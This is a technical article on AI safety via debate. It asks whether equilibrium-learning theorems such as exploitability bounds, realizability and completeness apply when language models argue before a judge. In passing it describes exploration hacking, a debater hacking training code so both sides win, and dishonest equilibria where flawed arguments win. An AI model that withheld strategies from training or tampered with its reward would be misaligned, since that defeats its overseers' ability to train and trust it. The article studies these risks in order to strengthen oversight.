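# Do debates between language models meet the assumptions of equilibrium-learning theory?

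## What do equilibrium-learning theorems promise about a debate?

Debate training is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that humans cannot easily check. Two language models argue about an answer in front of a judge, the judge names a winner, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes each model more likely to argue in the ways that won. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to give accurate feedback to systems more capable than the people supervising them. Supporters of debate hope that training settles at an equilibrium, where neither model can win more often by changing only its own behaviour, and that honest argument wins there.

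Equilibrium-learning theorems guarantee that a learning procedure comes close to an equilibrium after a finite number of games, provided that the game, the models and the training data satisfy certain structural assumptions. These assumptions hold almost automatically in a game with a handful of moves, but it is far from obvious that they hold in a debate, where the moves are paragraphs of English.

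### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the basic protocol. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to favour the debater who said the most useful true thing. The verdict is the only reward, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a trained model of the judge to decide most debates.

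"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration in advance but can assess the last one. A debate follows a single path through a tree of possible arguments that is too large to show anyone, and strong opposition is supposed to make that path informative about the rest of the tree. After training, the model can answer without a debate.

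The theoretical support for debate is an analogy with complexity theory. If both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial-time computation can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The same judge checking a single unopposed argument can settle only questions in NP, a class most computer scientists believe is much smaller. The result assumes optimal play and does not explain how a model would come to play that way.

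In many later versions, one debater, the answerer, proposes and defends an answer, and the other, the critic, attacks it. The transcript is the question plus everything said so far, and the next speaker responds to it.

### Policies, values and equilibria

*Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) gives the standard definitions for zero-sum games. These are slightly simpler for a debate, because all the reward comes at the end.

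A policy is a rule that gives each possible next message $m$ a probability, given the transcript $x$:

$$\mu(m \mid x).$$

A language model is already such a rule. Let $\mu$ stand for the answerer's policy and $\nu$ for the critic's. The value of a pair of policies is the probability that the answerer wins when the two meet:

$$V(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\nu}[r], \qquad r=1 \text{ if the answerer wins, } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

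The critic wins with probability $1-V$, so a smaller $V$ is better for the critic. A value function extends $V$ to the middle of a debate by assigning to every transcript the answerer's chance of winning from that point on.

A best response is the policy that does best against a fixed opponent. For the critic it is

$$\nu^{\dagger}(\mu)\in\arg\min_{\nu}V(\mu,\nu),$$

and for the answerer the minimum becomes a maximum. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ in which each policy is a best response to the other:

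$$V(\mu,\nu^*)\le V(\mu^*,\nu^*)\le V(\mu^*,\nu)\quad\text{for all }\mu,\nu.$$

Exploitability measures how far a pair is from that condition. It is the total that both players could gain by switching to best responses:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\mu,\nu)=\max_{\mu'}V(\mu',\nu)-\min_{\nu'}V(\mu,\nu').$$

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Other names for it are duality gap and Nash gap.

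### A debate with two moves each

Suppose the answerer can give an honest argument (H) or a flawed one (F), and the critic can reply with a general rebuttal (G) or a specific refutation (S). The general rebuttal raises doubts that would fit almost any argument, while the specific refutation identifies the exact step where the flawed argument fails. The entries are the answerer's probabilities of winning. These numbers illustrate a situation in which a flawed argument looks better than an honest one until someone points out the flaw.

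| | Critic plays G | Critic plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer plays H | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Answerer plays F | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The equilibrium is (H, S). If the answerer moves from H to F while the critic stays with S, the answerer's chance of winning falls from 0.65 to 0.10. If the critic moves from S to G while the answerer stays with H, the answerer's chance rises to 0.70, which is worse for the critic. Neither player gains by switching, so exploitability is 0.65 − 0.65 = 0, and the value of the game is 0.65.

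The pair (F, G), by contrast, has an exploitability of 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. Against G, the answerer can do no better than F, which wins 0.80 of debates. Against F, the critic's best reply is S, which would cut the answerer's win rate to 0.10, so the critic could gain the full 0.70 by switching from G to S. An observer who saw only the answerer's 80% win rate could not tell that the critic had a better reply. Measuring exploitability requires knowing the best responses, and these are not readily available in a debate between language models.

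In a real debate the critic reads the argument before replying. That makes little difference in this game because S is the better reply to both arguments, so the answerer still does best with H and the value stays at 0.65.

A policy also covers every question the models might face. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the relevant equilibrium is between policies or model weights, not between moves in an individual debate. Exploitability is then an average over questions. Two models that play (F, G) on one question in a hundred and (H, S) on the other ninety-nine have an exploitability of only 0.007, which does not show which question is the bad one.

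### From games played to exploitability

The two-move debate is small enough for a complete learning theorem. A learner who doesn't know the four probabilities plays each of the four pairings $m$ times, records how often the answerer wins, and outputs the equilibrium of the estimated table. If every estimate is within $\epsilon/2$ of the truth, the output has exploitability at most $\epsilon$. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent trials is far from its mean, shows how large $m$ should be. For $\epsilon=0.10$ and 95 percent confidence, 1,016 debates per pairing are enough, or 4,064 in all.

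Theorems about larger games have the same form. If the assumptions hold, then after

$$n\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\text{complexity}}{\epsilon^{2}}$$

games the learned policies have exploitability at most $\epsilon$ with high probability. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of games. The theorems differ mainly in what they count as complexity and in what they assume in order to keep it finite.

If the learner keeps a separate entry for every situation, as in the table above, complexity grows with the number of situations. Ding has a theorem of this sort for games that run over several steps. It also assumes a simulator, which lets the learner sample what follows any pair of moves in any situation. A table is hopeless for debates, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ different messages of 100 tokens, and a learner will see almost none of them. The learner has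 to generalise, which means replacing the table with a class of functions such as a neural network, and this step requires the structural assumptions.

*The Power of Exploiter* (2021) proves one of the central results for this case. Its algorithm trains a main player together with an exploiter, a second player whose job is to find the main player's weaknesses. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of games is

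$$n\;\approx\;\frac{T^{2}\,d\,\log N}{\epsilon^{2}},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in a game, $N$ measures the size of the function classes and $d$ is a measure of complexity called the Bellman–Eluder dimension. The number of possible situations has disappeared from the formula. That is a remarkable thing to be able to prove, and it is the reason why anybody might hope to apply such a theorem to language.

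The guarantee covers one player at a time, so bounding exploitability requires a second run with the roles reversed. If the assumptions hold only approximately, an error of order $T\sqrt{d}$ times the size of the violation remains, however many games the players play. With six steps, $d=100$ and violations of 0.001 in each of two assumptions, this error is about 0.12 before constants. The theorem bounds the number of games but not the computing time. The algorithm searches all the value functions still compatible with the data and picks the most optimistic one, and no efficient general method is known for this step, even with a single player. The theorem also does not cover gradient descent on a language model's weights, which is a different procedure.

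Four assumptions recur in this literature, though few theorems need all of them at once.

A network's model class is the set of functions it can represent under some setting of its weights. Realizability means that this class contains the value function or policy the theorem needs. In the two-move debate, a model class whose functions all score the answerer's argument but ignore the critic's reply could not represent the fall from 0.80 to 0.10.

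Completeness requires that backing up any value function in the class by one step gives a function that is also in the class. Backing up means computing the value of the present position from the function's scores for the next positions. A class can contain the correct final values and still fail this condition, because the intermediate estimates during learning can fall outside it.

Coverage means that the training data, or the model that generates them, give enough probability to the behaviour the debaters must learn. If the critic never produces S, the data contain only the left-hand column of the table, where F beats H 0.80 to 0.70.

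Low-dimensional features are a small number of quantities that summarise a transcript and the next moves well enough to determine the value. Where they exist, experience with some debates helps with others, and the number of games needed for learning grows with the number of features rather than the number of transcripts.

The exploiter theorem assumes realizability, completeness and low dimension. It does not need to assume coverage, because its algorithm chooses its own games and explores deliberately. A learner that works from a fixed set of debates cannot explore, so it has to rely on coverage.

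### Two claims in one

The statement "debate training converges to honest play" combines two claims, that training reaches an approximate equilibrium of the debate game and that the debaters are honest there. Irving and colleagues separated these claims from the beginning. Their central claim was that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they wrote that if this is true, one can hope that both debaters try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium. They also hoped that gradient descent can find an approximate equilibrium and stay near it. Buhl and colleagues make the same division in their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. Their first key claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, and their second is that in any such equilibrium the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.

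Either claim can be true without the other. The two-move debate has an honest equilibrium, but if the critic never discovers S, training ends at (F, G). If the judge is bad at following specific refutations, so that F wins against S with probability 0.70 instead of 0.10 and the other entries stay the same, then F is better than H against either reply. The equilibrium is then (F, S), and a learning algorithm guaranteed to converge to it ends up with the flawed argument.

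Since training never reaches an exact equilibrium, the second claim must also hold for approximate ones. Irving and colleagues admitted that their hope on this point was "far from a solid argument". In the two-move debate with its original numbers, the answerer's payoff against the critic's best reply is 0.55 lower with F than with H, so in a pair with exploitability $\epsilon$, the answerer uses F in at most $\epsilon/0.55$ of its debates. An exploitability of 0.10 therefore allows flawed arguments in up to 18 percent of debates, and 0.05 allows up to 9 percent. The bound on the critic is much looser. If the answerer is always honest, exploitability is only 0.05 even when the critic uses S in just one debate out of seven.

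Most of the theory specific to debate concerns the second claim, as does the experiment in the 2018 paper. In that experiment, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed. One argued for the true digit, and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when given six random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time after a six-pixel debate. The debaters chose each pixel by tree search rather than by a learned strategy, with 10,000 simulated continuations per move and full access to the judge. This approximates optimal play directly, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether training would find it.

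Later protocols have stronger guarantees, but they also assume that training converges to an equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) shows that the answering debater is correct with probability at least $1-5\epsilon$ if the conclusion does not hinge on a small set of evidence and the debaters claim only what they can establish. The paper proposes training by standard methods that converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds to it. It adds that one can judge whether training has succeeded from the answering debater's average payoff. This is reliable only if the opponent is close to its best response, since the answerer at (F, G) also has an excellent payoff.

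Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, improve on this for the same class of problems. In their protocol honesty is a dominant strategy (best whatever the opponent does), and the guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. They therefore expect training to be much more stable and tractable. This is plausible, because a debater's dominant strategy stays the same when its opponent changes. In the two-move debate only the critic has a dominant strategy; the answerer prefers H or F depending on what the critic does. But the theorems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* are about the protocol, and a debater still has to find its dominant strategy and be able to carry it out. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, complain more generally that earlier work analysed the game for a known judge and largely ignored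 the learning.

The evidence for the first claim is thinner. Buhl and colleagues cite efficient algorithms for games small enough to write out as tables, but they note that debate is not such a game and that gradient descent might not reach the equilibrium in a realistic time. They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. They know of no robust guarantee against it and call this a major gap.

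Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably, and they described a cycle that could prevent it. Both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies left to attack, forget how to expose them. Then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. In the two-move debate, the critic has very little incentive to keep exposing lies. Against an honest answerer, S is worth only 0.05 more to the critic than G, and detecting that difference from win-or-lose verdicts takes roughly 1,400 debates with each reply, by the usual statistical standards. Once the critic uses S in fewer than two debates out of thirteen, F is again the answerer's better choice.

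A convergence theorem would rule out such cycles for the algorithm it covers, but proving one requires assuming realizability, completeness, coverage and low dimension. These assumptions therefore bear on the first claim. None of them concerns truth or honesty, so a theorem that rests on them would hold just as well for a judge who rewards the flawed argument.

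## What kind of game is a debate between language models?

Each equilibrium-learning theorem applies to one kind of formal game, and a debate can be described as a game in more than one way. The choice determines which theorems apply and how many situations a learner has to master.

### Three formal models

The simplest model is a matrix game, in which both players choose once, at the same time, and a table gives the payoff. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate this way. Each player chooses from all the sentences of a given length $n$, giving $N=2^n$ possible actions, with $n$ in the hundreds or thousands. The table for the two-move debate also described a matrix game, with only two arguments on each side.

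A single simultaneous choice leaves out the fact that the critic reads the argument before replying. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) makes the same simplification and points out that it costs no generality, because a debate with several rounds converts into a matrix game, though possibly a dramatically larger one. The conversion replaces messages with complete plans. In the two-move debate, a plan for the critic specifies one reply to the honest argument (H) and one to the flawed argument (F), and each reply is either the general rebuttal (G) or the specific refutation (S):

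| | G to both | G to H, S to F | S to H, G to F | S to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerer plays H | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Answerer plays F | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Two arguments with two possible replies to each give four plans, ten arguments with ten replies to each give ten billion, and $M$ arguments with $M$ replies to each give $M^M$. For this reason, Ding objects to learning algorithms that treat sequential games as matrix games. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also defines its game as one where each player selects a whole strategy from a permitted class. This definition is enough to say what an equilibrium is, but it doesn't help work out how many debates it takes to find one.

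A Markov game keeps the order of play. The players move through a series of states, and the current state and the players' actions determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a debate the state is the transcript $x$, and a message $m$ leads to the longer transcript $xm$. Markov games normally let both players act at every step, but Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the standard way round this: the state records whose turn it is, and the other player gets a move that does nothing. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge awards a finished debate $x$ to the answerer, the value of every transcript under optimal play follows by working backwards:

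$$V^*(x)=\begin{cases}p(x) & \text{if the debate is over,}\\ \max_m V^*(xm) & \text{if the answerer speaks next,}\\ \min_m V^*(xm) & \text{if the critic speaks next.}\end{cases}$$

In the two-move debate this gives the same result as before: the answerer opens with H, and the value is 0.65.

Working backwards sets a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium, called subgame perfection, which requires the best reply after every transcript, including those that never occur. Suppose the answerer always plays H, and the critic always answers H with S but would use S against only a quarter of flawed arguments. The answerer would win 0.625 of its debates by switching to F, less than the 0.65 it wins with H. The pair is therefore an exact Nash equilibrium with zero exploitability, even though the critic would miss three-quarters of flawed arguments. In the simultaneous version the critic had an incentive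 of 0.05 to keep using S, but here it has no incentive to practise S against F, because F never comes up. The forgetting that Irving and colleagues feared does not lower the critic's win rate until its refutation rate falls below 3/14, or about 21 percent.

Markov games reduce a learner's work when different histories lead to the same state, as when two orders of moves reach the same chess position. Ding gives this as a reason to prefer Markov games to tree-shaped games. A debate does not have this advantage, because only one history leads to each full transcript. Grouping transcripts that the judge would treat alike might restore the advantage, but this requires assuming that such a grouping exists.

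The remaining model, the extensive-form game, is a tree in which some positions can look the same to the player whose turn it is. A set of positions that a player cannot tell apart is an information set, and a policy must act the same way at every position in the set. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which each player holds one card and the third stays hidden. A player with the queen who faces a bet cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so both positions belong to one information set. Each player has six information sets. A game has perfect information when every information set contains a single position. If a debate has perfect information, its extensive form is the same as the Markov game on transcripts.

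### When a debate has perfect information

A debate has perfect information, like chess, if the debaters take turns, both see everything said so far, and neither has access to relevant facts that the other lacks. An equilibrium then exists in which neither side randomises, because the backward calculation gives one best message at every point. This holds even if the judge knows far less than the debaters, because the judge is not a player and the judge's ignorance is part of $p(x)$.

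Simultaneous statements break perfect information. Irving and colleagues suggest them as a remedy if speaking first turns out to be an advantage or a disadvantage: both debaters write their next statement having seen only the earlier rounds. They warn that the result may be noisier or harder to learn. It can also change who wins. Suppose the answerer can hide a flaw in any of $k$ places, that each flaw has its own specific refutation, and that the wrong refutation works no better than G. A critic who reads first picks the right one and holds the answerer to 0.10. A critic who has to write at the same time can only guess, and if the answerer picks the place at random, the flawed argument wins with probability

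$$0.80-\frac{0.70}{k}.$$

With four places this is 0.625, so honesty is still the better choice at 0.65. With five it is 0.66, so the equilibrium is dishonest. The danger is greatest in the final round, because the critic has no further round in which to respond to what it has just read.

A language model may reason before it speaks, in text that its opponent never sees. This technically creates information sets, because the opponent cannot tell apart positions that differ only in the hidden text. But the verdict depends only on the public transcript. A theorem that Kuhn proved in 1953, which Garrido-Merchán restates, implies that a debater who follows a secret plan produces the same distribution of debates as some policy that looks only at the transcript. Private reasoning therefore does not change the value of the game for players with unlimited computing power.

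Irving and colleagues thought that debate between real models is somewhat like an imperfect-information game because the debaters can't see each other's thoughts. They proposed showing each debater the other's internal activations from earlier steps, which they expected to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. They also noted that limited capacity alone can make information imperfect. A network that cannot distinguish two transcripts has to treat them as one information set, even if it can see all of both.

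Private evidence is a more serious problem. If one debater has read a document that its opponent can't open, the opponent has to respond to claims it can't check. Garrido-Merchán gives a minimal example in which a player scores 1 for correctly guessing a coin toss. A player who sees the coin scores 1, and one who doesn't averages 0.5 whatever its policy, so training can't close the gap. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate over whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In their protocol for questions too large to show the judge, the debaters reveal small parts of the material, and the method works only if those parts can't be faked.

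Not knowing how the judge will decide is different from having hidden information. Debaters with a public transcript see everything in play but don't know how the judge will score it, while a poker player knows which hands beat which but not what the opponent holds. If the judge applies the same rule throughout, each verdict is evidence about the next, so debaters can in principle learn the rule, whereas a poker opponent's cards change with every deal. A pool of human judges with different tastes makes the verdicts noisier but adds no hidden information, provided that neither debater knows which judge it has.

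### A theorem that applies and does not help

Debates satisfy several of the usual conditions without any assumption about language. A limit on the number and length of messages makes the game finite. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and one side's win is the other's loss, although Irving and colleagues mention a debater that hacks the training code so that both sides win forever. Debaters also have perfect recall, meaning they never lose track of what they have seen and done. Garrido-Merchán observes that a transformer has this property only when its context window covers the whole episode.

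These are almost exactly the conditions of a strong theorem. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, study two-player zero-sum games that the players can learn about only by playing them. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the numbers of information sets of the two players, $A$ and $B$ their numbers of actions, and $H$ the number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm reaches exploitability $\epsilon$ after

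$$n\;\approx\;\frac{H^{3}(XA+YB)}{\epsilon^{2}}$$

games. Realizability, completeness and coverage do not appear among the conditions, because the algorithm keeps a separate entry for every information set and does its own exploring. The guarantee covers the average of all the policies the players used during training, so a trainer who kept only the last one would not have it.

The difficulty is the size of $X$ and $Y$. Nearly all of the $10^{470}$ possible messages of 100 tokens are gibberish, so a fairer count would include only plausible text. If we assume, to keep the count low, that each token of plausible text carries one bit, then $2^{100}$ messages remain, or about $10^{30}$. This equals Chen and colleagues' $2^n$ with $n=100$.

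In a debate on a single question with one message from each side, the answerer has one information set and $10^{30}$ actions. The critic has an information set for every argument it might face, with $10^{30}$ replies in each, so $YB$ is about $10^{60}$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is roughly $10^{62}$ debates even without the factor $H^3$. Running a billion debates per second since the Big Bang would have produced about $4\times10^{26}$. Counting each token as a separate action doesn't help, because every partial message then adds an information set. Treating a trillion paraphrases as one argument would still leave $10^{18}$ arguments and $10^{36}$ pairs of argument and reply, and a rule for grouping paraphrases is already a structural assumption.

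A better algorithm of the same kind would not solve this problem, because Bai and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs on the order of $(XA+YB)/\epsilon^2$ games in the worst case. The hard case in their proof is equivalent to a slot machine with $A^H$ arms, each with its own unknown payoff. A learner choosing a speech of $H$ tokens faces the same problem if it can't use the verdict on one speech to predict the verdict on any other. Actual judges are presumably less arbitrary, and similar arguments tend to get similar verdicts. The lower bound therefore leaves open whether debaters can learn, but a proof that they can has to assume something about how verdicts on different transcripts are related.

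When it explores, the algorithm uses little of what a language model already has. It chooses each action with probability proportional to the number of later situations the action leads to. If all messages have the same length, every token leads to the same number of situations, so exploration produces uniformly random strings.

Other games played in text can have far fewer valid moves than possible texts. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which presents an arena for testing language models in multiplayer games, also defines the action space as all token sequences a model can generate. But its game engines can only read moves written in a particular syntax, so the formal model specifies a subset of admissible actions in each state. A debate has no such restriction, since the judge will read any text.

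### What the known effect of a token is worth

In most reinforcement learning problems, a learner has to find out where its actions lead. Text generation avoids this difficulty because the next state is always the existing text plus the token the model just wrote. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, note that this makes training a single model statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit, where the learner sees a context, makes one choice and receives a reward, and the choice doesn't affect the next context. Here the context is the prompt and the choice is the entire response.

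A hundred decisions about tokens followed by one reward thus give the learner the same information as one decision among $10^{470}$ responses. This simplifies the theory because, with only one step, backing up any function gives the expected reward, so completeness requires only realizability. The equivalence applies to the amount of data but not to computation, since the learner still has to find a good response among all those strings.

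Known transitions also help in a debate, up to a point. A trainer can restart a debate from any transcript by pasting it into the context, so the simulator that Ding's tabular theorem requires is already available. And since nothing uncertain happens while a debater is writing, a debate of six 100-token messages can be analyzed as having six steps, not 600.

The full equivalence fails once a debater has to speak again after its opponent. If the answerer speaks only once, it still faces a bandit, with a reward averaged over the critic's possible replies. Suppose instead that it opens with $m_1$, the critic with policy $\nu$ replies with $c$, and the answerer closes with $m_2$. The value of the opening is

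$$Q_\nu(x,m_1)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\nu(\cdot\mid xm_1)}\Big[\max_{m_2}\,p(xm_1cm_2)\Big].$$

The maximum is inside the average because the answerer chooses its closing message after reading the reply. The value of an opening therefore depends on which replies are likely and how well the answerer could respond to each. This is a multi-step problem in which the critic's policy determines the random transitions. Completeness is again a separate requirement. Some theorems handle unknown transitions by assuming that the transition probability matrix has low rank.

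The transitions also change during training. Garrido-Merchán stresses that a learner in a game faces an ordinary one-player problem exactly when its opponents' policies are fixed, which they aren't if the opponents are also learning. In the two-move debate, F's win rate falls from 0.80 to 0.10 when the critic switches from G to S, although the question, the argument and the judge stay the same. A record that pools equal numbers of debates from before and after the switch gives F a win rate of 0.45, which is wrong for both critics. Even a debater that speaks only once has this problem, because the average reward of its message depends on a policy that is changing.

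The verdict on a complete transcript doesn't become outdated in this way, because $p(x)$ doesn't depend on which policies wrote $x$. A trainer who controls both models and keeps the transcripts can therefore reuse old debates as evidence about the judge, even when the win rates computed from them no longer describe either debater.

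## Can a network represent the values the theorems estimate?

A judge gives a verdict only on a finished debate, but a debater choosing an opening needs to know the value of an unfinished one. In the theorems for large Markov games, the learner estimates this value with a function it picks from a class. If the class contains the right functions, the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of possible transcripts.

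### Backing up a debate

A Bellman operator takes a guess $f$ about the value of later positions and computes the value it implies one step earlier. In a general Markov game, the operator treats each possible next position as a small matrix game with $f$'s scores as payoffs, solves it, averages the solutions over those positions, and adds any reward earned on the way. In a debate, this reduces to taking the largest $f(xm)$ if the answerer speaks next and the smallest if the critic does, which is one step of the backward calculation that gave $V^*$, with $f$ in place of the true values.

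In the two-move debate, the correct final scores are 0.70 and 0.65 after the honest argument (H), and 0.80 and 0.10 after the flawed one (F). The critic picks the smaller score, so backing up once gives 0.65 for H and 0.10 for F. The answerer picks the larger of these, so backing up again gives 0.65 for the question. If the guess had 0.75 in place of 0.10, F would get a value of 0.75, and the answerer would open with it.

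*The Power of Exploiter* calls this the Nash Bellman operator. It also uses a μ-Bellman operator, which fixes the answerer's policy at $\mu$ and optimises only the critic's, so the maximum becomes an average over the messages that $\mu$ would send. For an answerer that opens with H and F equally often, the question has value $(0.65+0.10)/2=0.375$. The exploiter needs this operator to estimate how badly a given policy can lose.

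The theorem's realizability assumption therefore has two parts. The class must contain the equilibrium value function. For every function $f$ in the class, it must also contain the value of the policy $\mu_f$ against that policy's best response, where $\mu_f$ is what the answerer would do if $f$ were correct. Most functions in a large class are wrong and induce bad policies, so the class must also contain the correct value functions for those bad policies.

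*A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Xiong, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) makes the same two-part assumption for a different algorithm. This algorithm draws a value function at random, favouring those that fit past games and those that are optimistic, instead of searching for the most optimistic one.

*The Power of Exploiter* allows approximation, but it measures the approximation error at the worst position in the game. In the earlier example with six steps and $d=100$, a function class whose best function is off by one percentage point on a single transcript has a leftover error of about 0.6, even if no debater would produce that transcript.

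### What the value of a transcript gives away

If debate works as intended, correct answers usually win under best play and wrong ones usually lose. A network that represents these chances of winning exactly can tell correct answers from wrong ones as soon as the answerer has spoken. In the two-move debate, it would output 0.65 after H and 0.10 after F, so anyone who could read those numbers would not need to hear the critic.

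Assuming realizability is less circular than it sounds, because realizability means only that some setting of the weights produces the function, and training still has to find that setting. Irving and colleagues also expected a trained model to answer without a debate. But the assumption restricts the theorem to questions that a single network could answer directly with the right weights, while the complexity-theoretic case for debate was about much harder questions.

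*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026), which concerns training a single language model, cites constructions in which computing the value function is P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. A transformer that outputs a score in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of shallow computations that most researchers believe is strictly smaller than P. If it writes out a chain of reasoning before the score, it can solve any problem in P. Debate with optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is larger than P, so in the worst case even a value model that reasons first would be unable to compute the value function.

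These results describe how difficulty grows with debate length. If debates have a maximum length, a large enough network can represent any value function, so the practical question is whether a network of feasible size can come close.

The value may also be easy to represent because the judge is flawed. If the judge always sides with the more confident speaker, a small network could predict the winner under best play. The theorem's assumption would then hold, but the equilibrium would reward confidence.

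### Approximate values on typical transcripts

A trainer might reply that nobody needs exact values for every string of tokens, and that good approximations on the transcripts debaters actually write should be enough. Some theory supports this. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of learning from fixed data, bounds the error in a policy's estimated value by roughly

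$$\sqrt{C}\times(\text{root-mean-square error on the data}),$$

leaving out a factor for the number of steps. The error here is the mismatch between the function and its own backup, and $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a position and how often the data do.

The bound is weak when $C$ is large. Suppose the critic answers F with the specific refutation (S) in one debate out of a hundred, and the learned scores are perfect except there, where they are 0.80 instead of 0.10. The average error is only 0.007 and the root-mean-square error is 0.07. But a critic playing its best reply to F produces that transcript every time, a hundred times as often as it appears in the data, so $C$ is 100 and the bound is $\sqrt{100}\times0.07=0.70$, the full size of the mistake. An answerer who trusts the scores plays F, and its win rate against the best reply drops from 0.65 to 0.10.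 Players who optimise against a value function tend to seek out the places where it is wrong in their favour. Accuracy on typical transcripts is therefore enough only if they include the ones that best responses lead to.

It has been hard to train networks to estimate values accurately even on average. Shan and colleagues froze an 8-billion-parameter model and trained other networks to predict, from a partial solution to a maths problem, how likely the frozen model was to finish it correctly. Networks that output a number directly ended with similar errors at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and their results varied sharply across ten random seeds. Networks that reasoned in text before giving a score from 0 to 10 did better and improved more with size.

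The authors see this as support for the complexity argument. The evidence is suggestive, but their pipeline also trains the reasoning networks first on traces written by GPT-5, and partial maths solutions are not the worst cases constructed in the theory. Their task was also easier than estimating values in a debate. They could label a partial solution by having the frozen model continue from it several times and averaging the results. To label an unfinished debate with its equilibrium value, a trainer would have to know the best continuation for both sides.

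### Why a larger class can be worse

The algorithms here need completeness for both operators because they fit the values at one step to targets computed from their current estimate of the values at the next step. That estimate could be any function in the class, and if its backup lies outside the class, the fit fails no matter how much data there is.

A small example shows how this happens. Let $x$, between −1 and 1, measure how an answer is pitched, from far too cautious to far too confident. The critic makes the final move, calling the answer too cautious ($a=+1$) or too confident ($a=-1$), and the answerer's score is $a\cdot x$. Once the critic has chosen, this is a straight line in $x$. The critic always picks the charge that fits, however, so the value one step earlier is

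$$\min_{a=\pm1} a\cdot x=-|x|,$$

which has a bend at zero. At $x=-1,0,1$ the targets are −1, 0 and −1. The best any straight line can do is to stay flat at −0.5, which misses all three by 0.5. (If the scores are rescaled to winning probabilities, the miss is 0.25.) The correct advice to the answerer is to choose $x=0$, and no straight line can single it out, because a sloping line peaks at one end and a flat one has no peak.

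Adding $|x|$ to the functions available at the earlier step fixes this. But completeness fails if the final-step class then gains one more function, $a\cdot(x-\tfrac12)$, a mistaken guess that puts the ideal answer at ½. Its backup is $-|x-\tfrac12|$, which bends at $x=\tfrac12$. Every function in the earlier class is a straight line between 0 and 1, so each differs from this backup by at least 0.25 somewhere in that interval. Enlarging the class has broken completeness even though the true values haven't changed and the class still contains them.

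For this reason Xiong and colleagues call the assumption non-monotone. In ordinary prediction, a modeller whose function class is too poor can switch to a richer one, and at worst needs more data. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) notes that a richer class may violate completeness even more, and that the condition is unlikely to hold in practice. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this is odd, since adding one function to the class should not make learning much harder. *The Power of Exploiter* reduces the problem by using a separate class for the backups. Enlarging that class doesn't make the violation worse, but the number of games needed grows with the logarithm of its size.

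Neural networks can represent bends, but backing up a debate also requires search. Suppose each network reads a transcript once and outputs a score, the transcript so far is a logical formula, and the critic's reply assigns true or false to each variable. A small network can check whether the assignment satisfies the formula and give a low score if it does. Backing up that network produces a function that determines whether *any* assignment satisfies the formula, which is the standard NP-complete problem. For the class to be complete, a network in it would have to solve this problem in a single pass, and each further turn adds another layer of search. The same layering gives debate its power in the PSPACE argument. Real debates may never involve such problems, but completeness must hold for every function in the class, including those that resemble no actual judge.

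How much harm a violation of completeness does depends on the procedure. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* describes a 1996 result showing that repeatedly backing up values can diverge even with infinite data, perfect fitting and a one-parameter class that contains the true value function. A debate with a fixed number of turns avoids this divergence because the backing up stops at the first turn. Errors still accumulate along the way, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and one can rarely verify completeness in advance.

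### Realizability without completeness

Realizability is not enough for learning from fixed data in general. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* reports a 2021 proof that no algorithm can accurately estimate a policy's value from a reasonable amount of data, even if the class contains the exact value function and the data cover the policy in the usual sense. Standard methods cannot reliably choose between two candidate functions even when one is exactly right.

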